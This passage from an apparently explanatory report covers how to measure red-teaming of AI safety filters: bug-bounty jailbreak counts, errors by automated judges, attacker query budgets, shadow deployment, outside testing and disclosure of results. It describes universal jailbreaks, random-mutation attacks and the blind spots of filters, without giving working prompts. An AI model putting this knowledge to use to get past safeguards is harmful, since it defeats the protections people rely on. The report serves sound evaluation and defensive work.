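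The counts alone therefore don't show which design is stronger. Pooling the three newer designs gives eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time. That is better evidence for scoring the whole exchange, although pooling doesn't account for changes Anthropic made to its bounty programme over that period.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because red-team queries are not independent. A tester may send 1,000 small variations on one idea, which will all fail if the idea is bad. A tester who finds a weak spot can return to it and report several related vulnerabilities. If four people had found all 13 vulnerabilities, it might be more realistic to count them as four events. The upper end of the interval would then be about nine times the lower end, instead of about three times.

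Treating each tester as the unit of analysis would be better. An analyst could repeatedly draw testers at random from the list, with all their queries and findings, and recalculate the rate each time. The spread of the results would then reflect the differences between testers. The developer would need to publish, or at least keep, each tester's results.

Even the number of queries depends on whose queries are counted. Cunningham and colleagues counted only those from people whose refusal rate was above 5%, because some participants may have been using the programme for other purposes. This cutoff is sensible, but it would also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier.

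### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually have a language model judge whether each attack succeeded. The judge's mistakes then affect the measured attack success rate.

These mistakes add up when a tester makes many attempts. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly counts 2.3% of the harmless answers as harmful. If the tester makes 100 attempts at each request and stops at the first apparent success, the attack will seem to succeed on about 90% of requests. The real error is probably smaller, since plain refusals are easy to judge, but it always grows with the number of attempts.

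*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges can be unreliable at identifying harmful answers. The researchers attacked four open models, used an automated judge to select answers that seemed harmful, and had people rate 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, but this figure is uncertain because the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced sample of the rated answers, and these judges did little better than chance. On answers from one model, JailJudge had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

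Judges may still be useful on ordinary answers. Every answer in the sample had already fooled or convinced one judge, so easy cases, such as plain refusals, were mostly missing. But the sampled answers are the kind that determine an attack success rate. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of apparent successes that are real. If an attack seems to succeed on 60% of requests and half of those successes are real, the corrected rate is 30%. In one example, an attack that retries with random changes to the prompt had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

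This correction removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones that the judge missed. If testers know both error rates from a human check, they can correct for both:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{d - f}$$

Here *f* is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, and *d* is the share of real successes that it catches.

Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 600 answers. The judge counts an answer as a success only if it is compliant, relevant and reasonably complete. It matched the human labels 89% of the time, wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, and missed 23.6% of real successes. With these error rates, a reported success rate of 40% per attempt would mean a true rate of about 51%, and a reported rate of 2% could mean no successes at all. The 89% agreement may be slightly overstated, because the team re-examined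 only the cases where the judge and the human labels differed.

The missed successes affect the leaderboard more than they might seem to. A jailbreak counts as universal if the judge records success on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. If the judge misses 23.6% of real successes, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to qualify. In biology, the judge missed about a third, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The miss rate must vary, because ten biology jailbreaks qualified on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of any for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but say that this doesn't affect the comparison between models.

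A judge can also overstate the danger even when it is right that a model complied. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated whether the model went along with the request, so code that wouldn't run could count as harmful. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable detail but didn't check whether it was correct. Only a specialist can do that, so a tester should have specialists review at least a sample of the attacks that appear to succeed. Disguised requests made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so wrong answers may become less common.

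### Reporting the attacker's budget

An attack's success rate also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks under the same limit on queries to the target model. With five queries per request against Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that uses a second language model to revise its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests, compared with 43.5% for random changes. With 100 queries, random changes succeeded more often, on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5%.

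It is better to publish the success rate at every number of queries, because reporting only one of these budgets would give the wrong impression of the other. But He and colleagues stopped each attack at the first answer that a single automated judge flagged, so judge errors may explain some of the late gains from random changes.

*TRACE* (2026) uses a simple measure that combines effort and success. If $\bar b$ is the average amount an attacker spends on each request, the expected cost of one success is

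$$\hat c = \frac{\bar b}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

An attacker who spends 20 queries per request and succeeds on 4% of requests needs 500 queries per success. If the same attack on an unprotected model takes five queries and succeeds half the time, it needs 10 queries per success, so the guardrail has increased the number of queries needed by a factor of 50. A few requests may still be very easy to unlock even when this average is high, and the average is undefined when nothing succeeds. In that case, testers can report a lower bound. The $14,200 that FAR.AI gives for the two models it didn't break is such a bound, and it assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

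Researchers disagree about how to measure an attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures computation instead of counting queries, because a count treats every query as equal effort. It found that the computation needed to break a model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. He et al. object to measuring computation because outsiders can't observe it inside a closed model, and they add that repeated queries expose an attacker to rate limits and bans.

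The best measure of an attack's difficulty probably depends on what limits the attacker. The number of queries is a good measure if the company bans suspicious accounts, while expert hours matter more if the attack takes rare skill. Testers can record queries, expert hours and money, and should report them separately for each subject. Davies and his colleagues took about 30 times as long to break one model on biological misuse as on other harmful subjects, so a single average would not have described either accurately.

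### From shadow deployment to launch

Before launch, developers should test the assembled system as well as its parts. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, even when the classifiers worked. They recommend testing the system end to end in each environment where it will run.

A shadow deployment measures false positives well but is a poor way to find misses. On the invented service, the filter misses 10 harmful exchanges a day out of 10 million. If staff reviewed 10,000 unflagged exchanges chosen at random, they would have about a 1% chance of seeing a miss. They would be more likely to find misses by reviewing exchanges that scored just below the threshold, but this won't find attacks that the filter scored as completely harmless. A developer can look for those by sending known harmful requests from test accounts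 and checking how many get through. These requests can also reveal timeouts and missing settings.

A shadow deployment also can't show how people respond to being blocked, because the filter doesn't block anyone. Honest users may rephrase a question several times, and attackers may search for a weakness. A developer could learn about both by turning the filter on for a small share of traffic first.

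After launch, the daily number of flags is an easily tracked warning sign. If flags occur independently and average about 5,000 a day, the daily count would usually stay within about 140 of that average. A jump to 6,000 could mean that users have started asking about something new, that an update has changed the scores, or that someone is attacking the filter. Staff would need to investigate to find out which. Rerunning a fixed set of old attacks also helps, because a sudden drop in the detection rate on the same prompts would show that something in the system had changed.

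### Tests by outsiders

Developers have a reason to stop testing when the results look good, so outside testers are a useful check. In September 2025, OpenAI described its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary. The work under these agreements included attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and tests of whole products. In end-to-end biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

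UK AISI's access to models before release is voluntary, so it can end. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. These included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which came out on 22 September 2026. Anthropic had also not given AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, although AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Gaps like these would make AISI's comparisons over time less useful, since they depend on the same team testing successive models.

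Bug bounties bring in more testers, but the rewards influence what they look for. Anthropic raised its payments for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that worked on fewer questions. It also added a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least three-quarters of the detail an unprotected model would give. This suits a company worried mainly about weapons, but such a programme may receive few reports of narrow jailbreaks even if they are common.

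FAR.AI has also proposed a minimum standard, which asks developers to ensure that no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks it lists reliably works for weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails the standard lacks defences other companies already use, but that passing doesn't make a model secure.

### What to publish

Publishing a test lets others check it and helps developers fix weaknesses their systems share. It can also give attackers a working method. Some parts of a test report are much riskier to publish than others.

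| Detail | What readers can do with it | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and test dates | Check whether the scores apply to the current product | Low |
| Number of test cases and errors, harmful and harmless | Calculate confidence intervals and compare filters fairly | Low |
| The judge's error rates | Correct the attack success rate | Low |
| Testers' time, queries, money and feedback | Estimate how hard an attack would be | Low |
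| Results for each layer | See whether the layers miss the same requests | Moderate, since they may show attackers where to start |
| Working prompts | Reproduce the attack | High, at least until the developer fixes the weakness |

The first four rows contain most of what a customer or regulator needs, so developers have little security reason to leave them out. Publishing them also lets readers find mistakes. For example, readers can see the contradiction in Ahmed and colleagues' claim about their lower threshold only because the team published the scores.

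Deciding whether to publish working prompts is harder. Patches can miss close variants of a prompt, and FAR.AI built most of its attacks by adapting public methods. Keeping a prompt secret therefore protects less when the general method is widely known than when it is new. Publishing prompts can also contaminate benchmarks.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI removed details of successful jailbreaks from their public report, but sent the full version to the developers before release and offer it on request to governments, safety institutes and established researchers. GAO withheld both its prompts and its methods for getting around the safeguards, according to MeriTalk. FAR.AI's approach lets more people check the work, but someone has to decide who counts as an established researcher, and an unknown researcher with a good reason to see the full report may have to wait.
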